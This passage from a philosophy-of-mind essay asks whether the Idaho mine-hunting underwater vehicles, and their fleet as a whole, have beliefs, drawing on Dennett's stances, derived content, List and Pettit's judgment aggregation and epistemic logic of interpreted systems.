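The claim that people must take the intentional stance depends on ruling out the physical and design stances. Horn and colleagues dismiss the physical stance with good reason, since nobody would predict a search by calculating how electrons move in a circuit board. Their argument against the design stance is more surprising. They say the designers approached each mission from the beginning by thinking of the vehicles as agents with beliefs and goals. Because the vehicles "were designed to be intentional systems", they argue, anyone who tries to predict them from their design ends up predicting them as intentional systems, so the design stance "collapses" into the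 intentional stance.

This overlooks Dennett's point in *True Believers* that the design stance allows descriptions at many levels of abstraction. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do from its dial and alarm setting. Someone who wants a more accurate prediction can examine the gears, without yet asking what metal they are made of. The Idaho vehicles can also be described at several levels. At the most abstract level, the designers built the fleet to get every unknown object inspected. At a lower level, the leader multiplies three numbers for each pairing of a follower with an object and sends the order for the pairing with the highest product. The lines of the program are at a lower level still.

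At the top level, the collapse argument is close to right, because "the designers built it to get every object inspected" and "it wants to get every object inspected" support nearly the same predictions. But one can also describe the system at lower levels, which give different predictions. The intentional stance lets one predict that the leader will send some sensible follower to the object, while the formula and the leader's records let one predict which follower.

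The two stances sometimes lead to conflicting predictions. The program treats two sonar passes in a row as independent. A rational agent who knew that silt can hide a mine from both would be less confident than the program, and might order a third look with a different sensor. An engineer who has read the program knows that the vehicle won't order one. A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the vehicle is less than perfectly rational, or doesn't know about silt, but she has to know the program to choose between these corrections. If the design stance had collapsed into the intentional stance, the two couldn't conflict in this way.

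The designers thought in terms of beliefs, but that does not settle much either. People can set out to build a certain kind of machine and fail, as the inventors of perpetual motion machines have. A designer's plan to build a machine with beliefs shows what she hoped for, and perhaps what kind of description is worth trying first.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, written long before the Idaho project, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticised researchers who named parts of their programs after mental abilities. He called these misleading names wishful mnemonics. As *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes him, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott said the researcher should call the loop "G0034" instead, and see whether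 he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

The online essay *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes one of his examples. A program "knows" that happiness is a state of mind because it links an item called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but the program no longer looks as though it knows anything about happiness, because all of the apparent knowledge was in the English words.

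The same test gives mixed results for the Idaho vehicles, but their map does fairly well. Even if someone renamed the map "G0034" and removed the labels for its numbers, an observer could still discover that a number in a certain place tends to change when sonar passes over an object at the corresponding place on the seabed, and that the number then affects where the vehicles go. This connection doesn't depend on the map's name, whereas the HAPPINESS item had no connection with happiness.

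LCI does worse. One of its parts, a method for replacing lost vehicles, is called "imagination replacement". If it were renamed "G0035", it would be a procedure that decides when to depart from the standard replacement rule, and someone would have to show from its performance that it imagines anything. In 2009, Hallin and colleagues described the hypothetical reasoning more modestly, as a way to build contingency plans so that vehicles can prepare for changes in the mission. A test could establish whether it does that. Much of the language in the 2013 argument has the same weakness as the module's name. For example, Horn and colleagues assume part of what they need to prove when they write that a vehicle expects the others to "understand" its messages.

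*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* argues that such words can mislead the public and unconsciously influence how experts think of their own systems, though people may defend them as harmless shorthand among experts. It gives the example of David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo and said that AlphaGo only "thought it would win" toward the end of a match. Silver's shorthand did describe something, since AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning, but that estimate is far from everything a human player means by thinking she will win.

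### Comparing belief talk with a table of rules

If the design stance is available, belief talk has to compete with it. Suppose an engineer writes out a table of the vehicles' responses to messages. The six-slot language has 13 messages and 22 roles, so a table with one line for each combination has

$$13 \times 22 = 286 \text{ lines}$$

and probably far fewer once she merges the lines for swimmers that respond identically. For simple cases the table is hard to beat. It predicts that a swimmer that hears "Unknown Object" will write a 2 on its map, and it predicts this more exactly than "the swimmer now believes there is an object there".

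The table fails when a vehicle's response depends on what it has stored. The leader chooses a follower based on the positions of the objects and the orders it has already given, which no single message contains. The engineer can repair the table by adding the leader's map, its list of orders and the allocation formula. She can then predict the leader's behaviour better than she could with belief talk, but she may well not have this information while the vehicle is underwater. With belief talk, she can predict that the leader will arrange an inspection when it has a suitable follower, knowing only that a swimmer reported an object and that the leader received the report. McCarthy defended belief talk on similar grounds, for people who can't observe a machine's current state.

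*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard than convenience, called the unity condition. An animal searches for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all and only these cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. Talking about beliefs is worthwhile here because it groups together behaviour that has nothing else in common. It is harder to defend for a thermostat, because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

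By this standard, the vehicle's beliefs about individual objects look more like the thermostat's. Whether a vehicle learns that an object is a rock from its own inspection or from a neighbour, it writes a 3 in the cell, and any rule that treats the object as finished can read that 3. An engineer can therefore find what these cases have in common by looking at one number, and doesn't need to ascribe a belief to the vehicle.

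The argument that the vehicles have beliefs is stronger when several different procedures serve one purpose. A fleet might keep a search going by replacing a lost leader, reconstructing a damaged message or planning for a failing battery. The description "it is trying to finish the search" connects these procedures, while no single number in the program does. But message reconstruction and battery planning belong to LCI, much of which the Idaho researchers had designed but barely tested, and this weakens the argument.

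Horn and colleagues could give up the collapse argument and still keep much of their conclusion, because Dennett's test can be met even when other stances are available. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact, which doesn't change if a cleverer observer can manage without the stance. While setting out an objection to his view, he suggests that the best engineers may find it practically impossible to think clearly about a remote-controlled space probe without treating it as wanting and believing things. An underwater vehicle that spends long periods out of contact is a similar case.

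They also offer a practical argument that doesn't depend on the collapse. Following McCarthy, they point out that we don't have to ascribe beliefs to other people. We do it because it makes them easier to predict, and if that is a good enough reason with people, it should be good enough with machines. This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands more from a robot than from a colleague. But the ascription doesn't help equally in both cases, because nobody has a readable program for a colleague, as the Idaho engineers do for every vehicle.

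The argument most needs a measurement. One could give two people the same partial record of a mission and ask them to predict the next hour. The first would use the table and any stored data in the record, and the second would reason about beliefs and goals. If the second person did better across many missions, the vehicles would have a real claim to pass Dennett's test. Horn and colleagues argue that the intentional stance is indispensable but do not make this comparison.

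### Meaning that the designers supplied

A critic can accept that belief talk is useful and still deny that the vehicles have beliefs, arguing that their internal states have meaning only because people gave it to them. Philosophers call this derived content. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, illustrate it with the printed word "cat", which is about cats only because English speakers use it that way. A brain state, by contrast, needs no agreed convention to be part of someone's thought that the cat is on the mat. They hold that real cognition must involve non-derived content.

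Adams and Aizawa were arguing against the idea that a person's mind can extend into her tools. In an example from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's note as one of his beliefs. Adams and Aizawa reply that it isn't one, partly because the marks in the notebook have only derived content.

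The vehicle's map looks a lot like Otto's notebook. A 4 in a cell means "lethal object" because Rajala and Edwards chose that code. If they had used 3 for mines and 4 for rocks, and changed every rule to match, the vehicles would have behaved the same way.

Horn and colleagues give two replies. In the better known kind, they ask the reader to imagine a robot with a silicon unit that is a perfect functional model of a human brain. Denying that the robot has beliefs merely because the unit is silicon, or because someone designed it, would beg the question. They conclude that neither what something is made of nor whether someone designed it can settle whether it has a mind.

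This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that only living tissue can have beliefs, but Adams and Aizawa don't think that. They state that nothing in their definition restricts non-derived content to brains. The philosopher John Searle, however, would not accept the intuition on which the thought experiment depends. As Adams and Aizawa summarise him, he held in 1980 that content is an intrinsic causal property of things like brains. On that view, a silicon unit could copy how a brain is organised and still lack the property that gives thoughts their content, much as a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything.

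Even if we grant that a robot with a silicon brain would have beliefs, this is little evidence that the Idaho vehicles do. The imagined robot seems to have beliefs because it does everything that a human brain does, whereas the vehicle has a grid of numbers, a short list of messages and some rules for using them. The example shows that a machine can have beliefs even if someone designed it, so being designed is no reason to deny that the vehicle has them. To argue that it does have beliefs, one has to find something that it shares with the silicon brain and that matters for belief.

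In their other reply, Horn and colleagues try to supply this. Once at sea, a vehicle has to weigh its position, sensor readings, messages and mission time, compare possible actions by several competing criteria and choose between them, all without human help. They infer that the vehicle is the source of its own representations. But although the vehicle determines that a certain cell now holds a 4, its designers determined that a 4 stands for a mine. Similarly, the vending machine that moved to Panama accepts coins without help, but its owners still decide which coins it is there to accept. This kind of autonomy shows that the vehicle produces its own reports, but the objection was about what gives those reports meaning.

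The objection is weakened by its supporters' disagreement about where non-derived content comes from. Adams and Aizawa list several theories, and the vehicle might have such content on some of them. On Fred Dretske's theory, a state means that something is present if its function within the system is to indicate this. A 4 has the function of indicating mines, so the dispute is then whether a function counts when an engineer assigned it. Jerry Fodor's theory is roughly that a symbol means mines if there is a law by which mines cause the symbol, and if anything else that causes it does so only because mines do. Rocks sometimes cause a 4, perhaps only because the system responds to mines and some rocks look like them. If so, the 4 may mean "mine" on Fodor's theory too.

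*The holy grail of cognitivism*, a reply to Adams and Aizawa, objects that they have no criteria for what counts as a cognitive representation and no naturalistic theory of what determines its content. Without these, nobody can examine a vehicle and establish that its content is merely derived. Adams and Aizawa also leave open how much non-derived content a mind needs. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they say they see no good reason to think cognitive states must consist entirely of it. Pointing to one arbitrary code in the map is therefore not enough to show that the vehicle lacks beliefs.

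Adams and Aizawa make an argument that applies to any defence of machine beliefs based on Dennett. If Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike takes a stance toward him, then Ike's thoughts must also get their content from something, and it can't always be another person's stance. If Ike takes the stance because of some real property of Mike, then Mike seems to have had content of his own all along. Adams and Aizawa conclude that anyone who explains content through stances still needs non-derived content. The same regress would arise for a fleet whose vehicles counted as believers only because they treated one another as believers, since the content of each vehicle's beliefs would depend on another vehicle's. Dennett can answer that the patterns in a system's behaviour are real whether or not anyone takes a stance toward it, in which case the argument for the vehicles' beliefs again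 depends on how well ascribing beliefs to them predicts what they do.

Horn and colleagues also leave half of the objection unanswered. In the sentence they quote, Adams and Aizawa require cognition to involve "particular kinds of processes" as well as non-derived representations. Adams and Aizawa argue that a program that held a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge stored list would not be thinking, however sensible its replies. They say the same of chess programs that consider millions or billions of moves, because human grandmasters seem to consider very few. A vehicle that answers each message by applying a fixed rule is much like the program with the stored list. However, Adams and Aizawa admit that cognitive scientists can't yet say much about which processes are the right ones, so this half of the objection also gives a reason to doubt that the vehicles have beliefs, but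 no usable test.

### Belief by degrees

Horn and colleagues propose a sliding scale of how fully a system is a believer, with people at one end and stones, which have no beliefs, at the other. They don't claim that a vehicle believes things in the way a person does. The scale doesn't measure how confident someone is in a particular belief. A person can be a believer in the fullest sense and still be only slightly confident that it will rain.

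They argue for the scale by ranking organisms. Microbes and sea slugs are near the bottom, followed by insects, lizards, birds and mammals, with dolphins, chimpanzees and perhaps the octopus just below humans. Neighbours in the series differ only a little, so any line between believers and non-believers would be arbitrary. This argument has the form of a sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. They resolve it by denying that belief is all or nothing.

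The lack of a sharp boundary isn't enough to show that the vehicles have beliefs. No exact number of grains marks the start of a heap, but a single grain is still not a heap, even to a small degree. Similarly, belief might have no exact starting point, and many systems could still clearly have none. Horn and colleagues accept that a stone has none, so they have to show separately that the vehicle is in the grey area or above it. Their series of animals can't show this, because the vehicle isn't an animal and has no obvious place in the series. A different series could simplify the silicon brain a little at a time until it became an Idaho vehicle, but a few more simplifications would turn it into a thermostat and then a light switch.

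To place the vehicle, one needs something to measure. Horn and colleagues expect three things to go with richer belief: sensitivity to different types of information, the ability to represent situations that aren't actual, and the range of actions the system can take in response. They don't say how to measure any of these, but one can suggest ways.

To measure sensitivity, an experimenter could change one input at a time, such as the sonar reading, the position, a message or the mission time, and record which changes affect what the vehicle does. Counting the possible inputs would exaggerate its sensitivity, because the vehicle may respond identically to most of the 8,192 forms a 13-bit message can take. Counting every direction the vehicle can steer would similarly exaggerate its range of actions. It is more useful to count the different things it can do about a problem, such as inspecting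 an object, sending another vehicle or asking for permission to report it.

Testing whether the vehicles can represent non-actual situations would require a comparison. One could run the same missions with hypothetical reasoning switched on and off, and see whether a vehicle copes better with a low battery or a lost neighbour when it is on. One would also need to check that the vehicle doesn't record suppositions in the map as facts.

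Dennett's thermostat example suggests also measuring how difficult it would be to attach the system to a different task without reorganising it. The Idaho group's fleet could be used to test this, because the group gave it a second mission, measuring the magnetic fields of ships. The fraction of the program they had to rewrite would roughly indicate how specifically the program's states were about mines.

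These measurements won't always produce a single ranking. A vehicle scores higher than a thermostat on all of them, so it ranks higher however we weight them. But a bee probably has more senses and a wider range of actions than the vehicle, while a vehicle with working LCI might be better at considering what hasn't happened. Which of the two is the richer believer depends on how much each ability counts, and Horn and colleagues give no weights.

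It is also unclear what the scale measures. Horn and colleagues expect more complex systems to have richer intentionality, which would be a property of the vehicle, but they also say complexity should go with how seriously we take talk of a system's beliefs, which is our own attitude. Finding a correlation between complexity and richness would require measuring richness independently of complexity. Since they rely on Dennett, the natural measure is how much ascribing beliefs to a system improves predictions of its behavior. Until someone measures that, "the vehicles believe in a reduced degree" means little more than that the vehicles are simpler than we are.

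### Extending the argument to other systems

Horn and colleagues extend their argument to any multi-agent system with two features, since almost nothing in the argument depends on mines or water. First, the system's members must ascribe intentional states to themselves or one another in order to do their ordinary work. Second, its designers must have designed it to be an intentional system. The Idaho fleet has the first feature because its vehicles communicate and reason hypothetically, but other processes could produce it in other systems.

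The requirement about design is too easy to meet. The makers of a warehouse fleet might describe every robot as having goals and beliefs, even though each robot just drives in order to the shelves on a list sent by a central computer. By the reasoning of the collapse argument, everyone else would then have to treat the robots as believers because their makers think of them that way. McDermott's advice to rename the parts applies just as well here, and the new names would be "list" and "motor".

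The requirement that members ascribe states to one another is much more demanding, and some systems may meet it better than the Idaho vehicles did. Two warehouse robots without a central computer could each keep a separate record of which blocked aisles the other has heard about, and warn it only about those it hasn't. If the first robot saw the second heading for an aisle that the first knew was blocked, it could predict a wasted trip because its record showed that the second hadn't heard about the blockage. The first robot would then be using the second's false belief to predict what the second does, and an engineer could confirm this by altering the record and checking whether the prediction changes.

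## Whether a fleet has beliefs of its own

An engineer might say that a whole fleet, not just one of its vehicles, believes the northern lanes are clear. Two papers from the Idaho group defend this way of talking. *Using collective intentionality to model fleets of autonomous underwater vehicles* (Ray, O'Rourke and Edwards, 2009) describes a framework for designing fleets with collective intentionality. Horn and colleagues quote a definition from Ray and colleagues, by which a group has this property if it pursues a goal as a group and uses "distributed states that are jointly directed at the goal". In Ray and colleagues' example, the vehicles gather information in different places and must exchange it to produce a map, so they conclude that the fleet itself makes the map, and that this is more than the sum of what the vehicles do.

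Ray, O'Rourke and Edwards (2009) compare a fleet to an ant colony in *The ontological status of autonomous underwater vehicle fleets*. They argue that some predicates apply to colonies but never to single ants, since only a colony can relocate or nurture its queen. They call such behaviour emergent and say that agents acting this way can count as one entity. They also advise designers to treat what each vehicle does and what the fleet does as separate levels.

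The advice is sensible whether or not fleets have beliefs. *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics* (2023) presents an architecture with a similar division, in which a group-level choice guides each vessel's own decisions, and reports a two-hour field demonstration with eight unmanned surface vessels. But a fleet-level description can be useful even if the fleet has no mind.

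### How much "emergent" adds

With enough time and battery power, one Idaho vehicle could map the whole area alone. The vehicles therefore need to cooperate to finish a large search quickly, but not to make a map. Even that need doesn't imply that the fleet has a mind, since people also need to cooperate to lift a piano, and nobody infers from this that the group has a mind.

An engineer who knew what each vehicle had scanned and which messages had arrived could calculate every cell of the map without treating the fleet as an agent in its own right. She would need a formula for combining the results, because the detection probabilities of repeated passes don't simply add up.

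Hutt, Warwick and Goodhew (2007), in *Emergent Behaviours In Autonomous Robots*, use "emergent" more narrowly, for behaviour that isn't explicitly specified in the simple systems that produce it. Map-making isn't emergent in this sense, because Rajala and Edwards wrote the map into every vehicle's program. The European CoCoRo project's swarm of 41 underwater robots is a better candidate. In Robohub's *The Year of the CoCoRo Video #08/52* (2015), the project's "Lily" robots exchange light pulses that form a wave through the group, and changes in pulse frequency turn the whole group toward a target. If each robot's rules cover only when to flash and how to move, the group's turn is emergent in the narrow sense.

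Even behaviour that only a group can show and that no member intends wouldn't give the swarm beliefs. A traffic jam, for example, has no beliefs, though it can travel backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards.

Dennett's test gives Ray and colleagues a better argument than emergence does. Suppose a swimmer reports an unknown object and the leader then disappears. Someone who treats the fleet as wanting every object inspected can predict that a new leader will eventually send a follower to inspect it, without knowing which vehicle will take over. The goal persists when the vehicles pursuing it change, which is a reasonable case for ascribing it to the fleet, although this depends on the new leader having received the swimmer's report.

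### Whether part of a believer can be a believer

Horn and colleagues accept that both the fleet and its vehicles have beliefs, but they consider the objection that a fleet's having beliefs may seem to count against its vehicles having any. You may believe that Stevie Wonder is a great musician, but your left hand doesn't, and it sounds odd to say that your brain does. If no part of an intentional system is itself an intentional system, and the fleet is one, then its vehicles have no beliefs.

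The argument is valid, but the examples barely support its general premise. It is odd to say that a brain admires Stevie Wonder, but this suggests at most that a part doesn't share that particular belief with the whole. Horn and colleagues make the related point that people's lack of believing parts could be an accident of how they are built.

They then offer the immune system as a part of a person that does have intentional states. It carries information about what it meets in the body, acts on that information, and works to restore health, often without the person's awareness. They note that we would say "my immune system did that" rather than "I did that", but this wording proves little, since we would also say that the stomach, not the person, digested lunch. Vaccination is a better argument for their view. A vaccine makes the immune system respond to something harmless as it would to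 an infection, which one could describe as giving it a false belief. But a biologist can also explain the response by how molecules fit together, so a critic who doubts that the vehicles have beliefs will probably doubt that the immune system does too.

Their reply about human groups is much stronger. Football teams, nations and orchestras are the standard examples of collective intentionality, and their members plainly have beliefs. The objection fails whether or not such groups are intentional systems. If an orchestra is one, then a part of an intentional system can be one too, and the objection's premise is false. If not even an orchestra is one, it is hard to see why a fleet would be, and the objection depends on a fleet being one. The reply shows only that the vehicles wouldn't lose their beliefs if the fleet had some, not that the fleet has any.

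Horn and colleagues add that the group's intentional states supervene on those of its members, by which they mean that the members' states determine the group's states without being identical to them. Whether this is right depends on how a group combines many judgments into one.

### A verdict that no vehicle reached

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the best independent argument for group belief. It starts from a problem that legal scholars found in courts with several judges, which applies readily to vehicles. Suppose three vehicles examine a contact, and it is a mine if and only if it is both metallic and mine-shaped.

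| | Metallic? | Mine-shaped? | Mine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Vehicle 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each vehicle's judgments are consistent, a fleet that adopts all the majority judgments is inconsistent, because it holds that the contact is metallic, that it is mine-shaped, and that it isn't a mine.

The fleet could vote only on the conclusion and decide that the contact is not a mine. List and Pettit call this the conclusion-driven approach. In the premise-driven approach, the vehicles vote on metal and shape, and the fleet derives its conclusion from the results. It then decides that the contact is a mine, although two of its three vehicles disagree.

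List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments (universal domain), give every member equal weight (anonymity), and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgments on that proposition (systematicity). No such procedure can guarantee a group view that is complete, consistent and closed under deduction, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

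The table is enough to prove this for three vehicles. "It is metallic", "it is mine-shaped" and "it is not a mine" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the fleet to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the fleet rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the contact is a mine. That implies the contact is metallic, which the fleet has rejected.

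A real group has to compromise to keep its judgments consistent. It can let one member decide, much as the Idaho vehicles rely on a single follower to classify an object. It can also require more than two thirds of its members to agree, which keeps the accepted judgments consistent when there are three questions. No judgment in the table reaches that threshold, however, so the fleet would have no opinion about the contact. Majority voting can still give consistent results if the members happen to disagree in the right pattern. If vehicle 3 had answered no to both premises, the vehicles could be ordered from most to least inclined to say yes, and the majority view would be consistent and match vehicle 2's.

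When one vehicle decides, or the vehicles line up in this way, some vehicle holds every judgment that the fleet holds, and there is little reason to count the fleet as a separate believer. The premise-driven approach is different. If a contact must also be the right size to be a mine, the fleet can reach a verdict that every vehicle rejects:

| | Metallic? | Mine-shaped? | Right size? | Mine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
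| Vehicle 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vehicle 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vehicle 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fleet, from the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

List and Pettit give a case of the same form, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise for a safety measure. All of them oppose giving up the rise, yet a majority accepts each of the reasons for doing so.

An engineer could have a good reason to build a fleet this way. Go back to two premises, and suppose that each vehicle judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of three then gets a given premise right with probability

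$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$$

If the contact is a mine, the premise-driven fleet recognises it with probability 0.896² ≈ 0.80. A single vehicle gets both premises right with probability 0.64, so a majority vote on the conclusion recognises the mine with a probability of only about 0.70. For a mine-shaped rock, the premise-driven fleet raises a false alarm about 9% of the time, compared with about 7% for the vote on the conclusion. That increase may be acceptable when a missed mine can sink a ship.

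This also shows what is wrong with a simple version of supervenience, in which a fleet's judgment on a proposition depends only on its vehicles' judgments on that proposition. Suppose the three vehicles in a second fleet judge the two premises yes/yes, no/no and no/no. They vote on "mine" exactly as in the first table, one for and two against, but both premises now fail, and the premise-driven verdict changes to "not a mine". List and Pettit (2006) argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition generally depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, not on their judgments about that proposition alone. They add that this makes group agency "nothing mysterious".

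Horn and colleagues' version of supervenience can accommodate that, but it also has to include the procedure. The same votes can give different verdicts under the premise-driven and conclusion-driven approaches, so working out what the fleet judges about the contact requires knowing which rule it uses as well as what each vehicle judges.

### Building group attitudes from members' attitudes

Other accounts rely more on the members' own attitudes. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared activity through individual intentions and the relations between them. Roughly, each person intends that they act together and knows that the others intend it too. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller require a mutual belief that each person will do his part as long as the others do theirs. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) argue in *On Acting Together* that this condition is too weak.

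Their example is a convoy of two cars. Driver A leads until driver B knows his way home, and each will do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if both are considerate, if A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A has given up and make other plans.

Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal, which two agents have when:

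1. They mutually believe that the goal isn't yet achieved. (Each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it achieved.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, is impossible or has lost its point, they mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal. An agent with a weak goal is either still pursuing the original goal, or privately thinks it is achieved or impossible and wants to make that mutually believed.

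Under the weak goal, a vehicle that found its lanes blocked by nets couldn't just go home, because it would still be committed to telling the others. An experimenter could test this by blocking one vehicle's lanes in simulation and recording whether it informs the others before it leaves. Passing wouldn't be conclusive, since a vehicle with no beliefs about the others would send the same message if it had a fixed rule to transmit before leaving.

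The definition also works poorly at sea. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach the right mutual belief, but the Idaho vehicles use a channel that loses messages. As a workaround, Levesque and colleagues suggest giving the commitment an expiry date.

On this account, a joint goal is always a goal of each member too. Levesque and colleagues prove this from their definition, and they expect a group's mental states to "ultimately reduce to" those of its members. On List and Pettit's account, however, a fleet can judge that a contact is a mine even when every vehicle judges that it isn't. The two theories don't strictly conflict, because one is about commitments and the other about judgments. But finding one vehicle without the goal shows that the fleet doesn't have it jointly, whereas checking each vehicle's judgment doesn't establish what the fleet judges.

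The joint-intention account also requires more of the vehicles, since each must have beliefs about what the others believe, and there is little evidence that the Idaho vehicles do. Ants presumably don't either. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) develops a notion of collective goals that isn't tied to particular states inside the agents. That notion would fit a colony or a simple fleet better, though a collective goal is not the same as a collective belief.

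### Checking a belief that no vehicle holds

Suppose an engineer claims that the fleet in the second table believes the contact is a mine. The vehicles' individual verdicts seem to contradict her, because all three are "no". To support her claim, she needs evidence about the fleet's procedure and what the fleet does with the result.

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes between aggregate attitudes, which summarise what the members think; common attitudes, which the members share and are aware of sharing; and corporate attitudes, which belong to the group as an agent in its own right. A log showing that two of three vehicles answered "metallic" is evidence only of an aggregate attitude. The fleet has a corporate attitude only if the verdict derived from those answers guides what the fleet does, for example by making the vehicles keep clear of the contact and report a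 mine to the ship.

The engineer should first find the rule in the program that combines the votes, then collect each vehicle's answers on metal, shape and size as received by the vehicle doing the calculation. If vehicle 3's message is lost, the remaining votes are two to none on metal and tied on shape and size, and there may be no verdict. If each vehicle does its own calculation, one that missed a message can reach a different result from its neighbours, and ascribing any single belief to the fleet may then be wrong.

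She also has to check where the vehicles store the result. A vehicle can record that the fleet's verdict is "mine" without accepting it, as a judge can report a ruling from which she dissented. The 2006 Idaho map holds only one number per cell, so the fleet's verdict would overwrite the vehicle's own, and the vehicle itself would treat the object as a mine. The fleet can hold a belief that no vehicle holds only if the vehicles keep at least two separate records, one for their own verdict and one for the fleet's, or if the fleet's verdict is stored outside their maps.

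She can then test in simulation whether the premises drive the fleet's behaviour. She changes vehicle 1's answer on metal from yes to no and leaves everything else alone. All three vehicles still judge that the contact isn't a mine, as they did before the change. But only one vehicle now answers "metallic", so the fleet's verdict should change to "not a mine". If the fleet stops avoiding the contact, it was acting on a judgment that it derived from the premises and that no vehicle shared. If it keeps avoiding the contact, she has probably misidentified the rule, or the fleet doesn't act on the verdict.

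The test is harder to run on a fleet that never takes a vote. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), the robots reach group decisions through "opinions", numerical states that influence one another and change over time. An engineer could log these opinions, and if they settled on one option, that would be good evidence of what the group had chosen to do. It wouldn't show that the group believes anything in particular about its surroundings, because the robots don't have to agree on the state of the environment before they decide.

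## Defining what a machine knows from its possible states

An engineer with a complete model of a machine can try to define its beliefs by writing down which belief goes with which state. McCarthy proposed definitions of this form in 1979. His first example was a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke people who considered talk of machine beliefs sloppy thinking.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise changes nothing. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B pairs each of three states with one sentence. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what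 it believes. The sentences are in the observer's language, so the thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold".

Anyone can write down such a pairing, so McCarthy needs standards for judging it. A good B lets an observer account for much of the machine's behaviour by assuming that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The beliefs should also include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as new observations arrive, and match what the machine asserts unless it has a reason to lie. If two pairings explain the same behaviour, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs, which rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone.

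Several pairings may meet these standards, in which case McCarthy counts the machine as believing p only if all the reasonably good ones agree. He expects few serious conflicts, and compares the problem to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. This is more optimistic than Dennett's view of Brown and Jones. A thermostat is simple enough to be like a very short message, and McCarthy offers a second pairing for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says it isn't clear which pairing is better.

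He also describes a heating fault that made the upstairs of his house too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs helped him distinguish a false belief from a failed action, which need different repairs.

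### Knowledge as what a state rules out

McCarthy left his standards vague on purpose. Other computer scientists wanted a definition that depended less on the observer's judgement, and they found one for knowledge. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts two approaches. In the usual one, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from sentences it stores. In Rosenschein's alternative, situated automata, what a machine knows depends on how its states are related to the states of its environment. If a light on the vehicle's panel comes on only when the hull is leaking, a vehicle with the light on carries the information that it is leaking, even if it stores no sentence about leaks.

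Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, state the definition for a system with several components. Each component has a local state, and a global state consists of all the local states plus the state of the environment. Component i knows p in global state s if p is true in every possible global state in which i has the same local state:

$$K_i\,p \text{ holds in } s \iff p \text{ holds in every } s' \text{ with } s'_i = s_i$$

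A model of this kind, together with a rule for which facts are true in which states, is an interpreted system. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) is a book-length treatment of the subject. Philosophers had already defined knowledge as truth in all the worlds that someone considers possible. *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (Sergot, 2008) notes a common complaint that such worlds have no clear connection with the states of a computer. In an interpreted system the worlds are the computer's states, so an engineer can list them.

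Suppose a swimmer has reported an object in one cell of the map, so two vehicles' maps both hold a 2 there, for an unknown object. Vehicle 1 inspects the object, changes its own number to 3 for a rock or 4 for a mine, and broadcasts the verdict once. The broadcast may not arrive. For now, assume that inspections are never wrong and that noise never turns one verdict into the other. If a vehicle's local state is just its number for this cell, the system has six possible global states:

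| State | Object | Vehicle 1's map | Vehicle 2's map | Who knows it is a mine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Mine | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| b | Rock | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| c | Mine | 4 | 2 | Vehicle 1 |
| d | Rock | 3 | 2 | Neither |
| e | Mine | 4 | 4 | Both |
| f | Rock | 3 | 3 | Neither |

Vehicle 1 holds a 4 in states c and e, and the object is a mine in both, so in state c vehicle 1 knows that the object is a mine. Vehicle 2 holds a 2 in states a, b, c and d. The object is a rock in two of those, so in state c vehicle 2 doesn't know whether the object is a mine.

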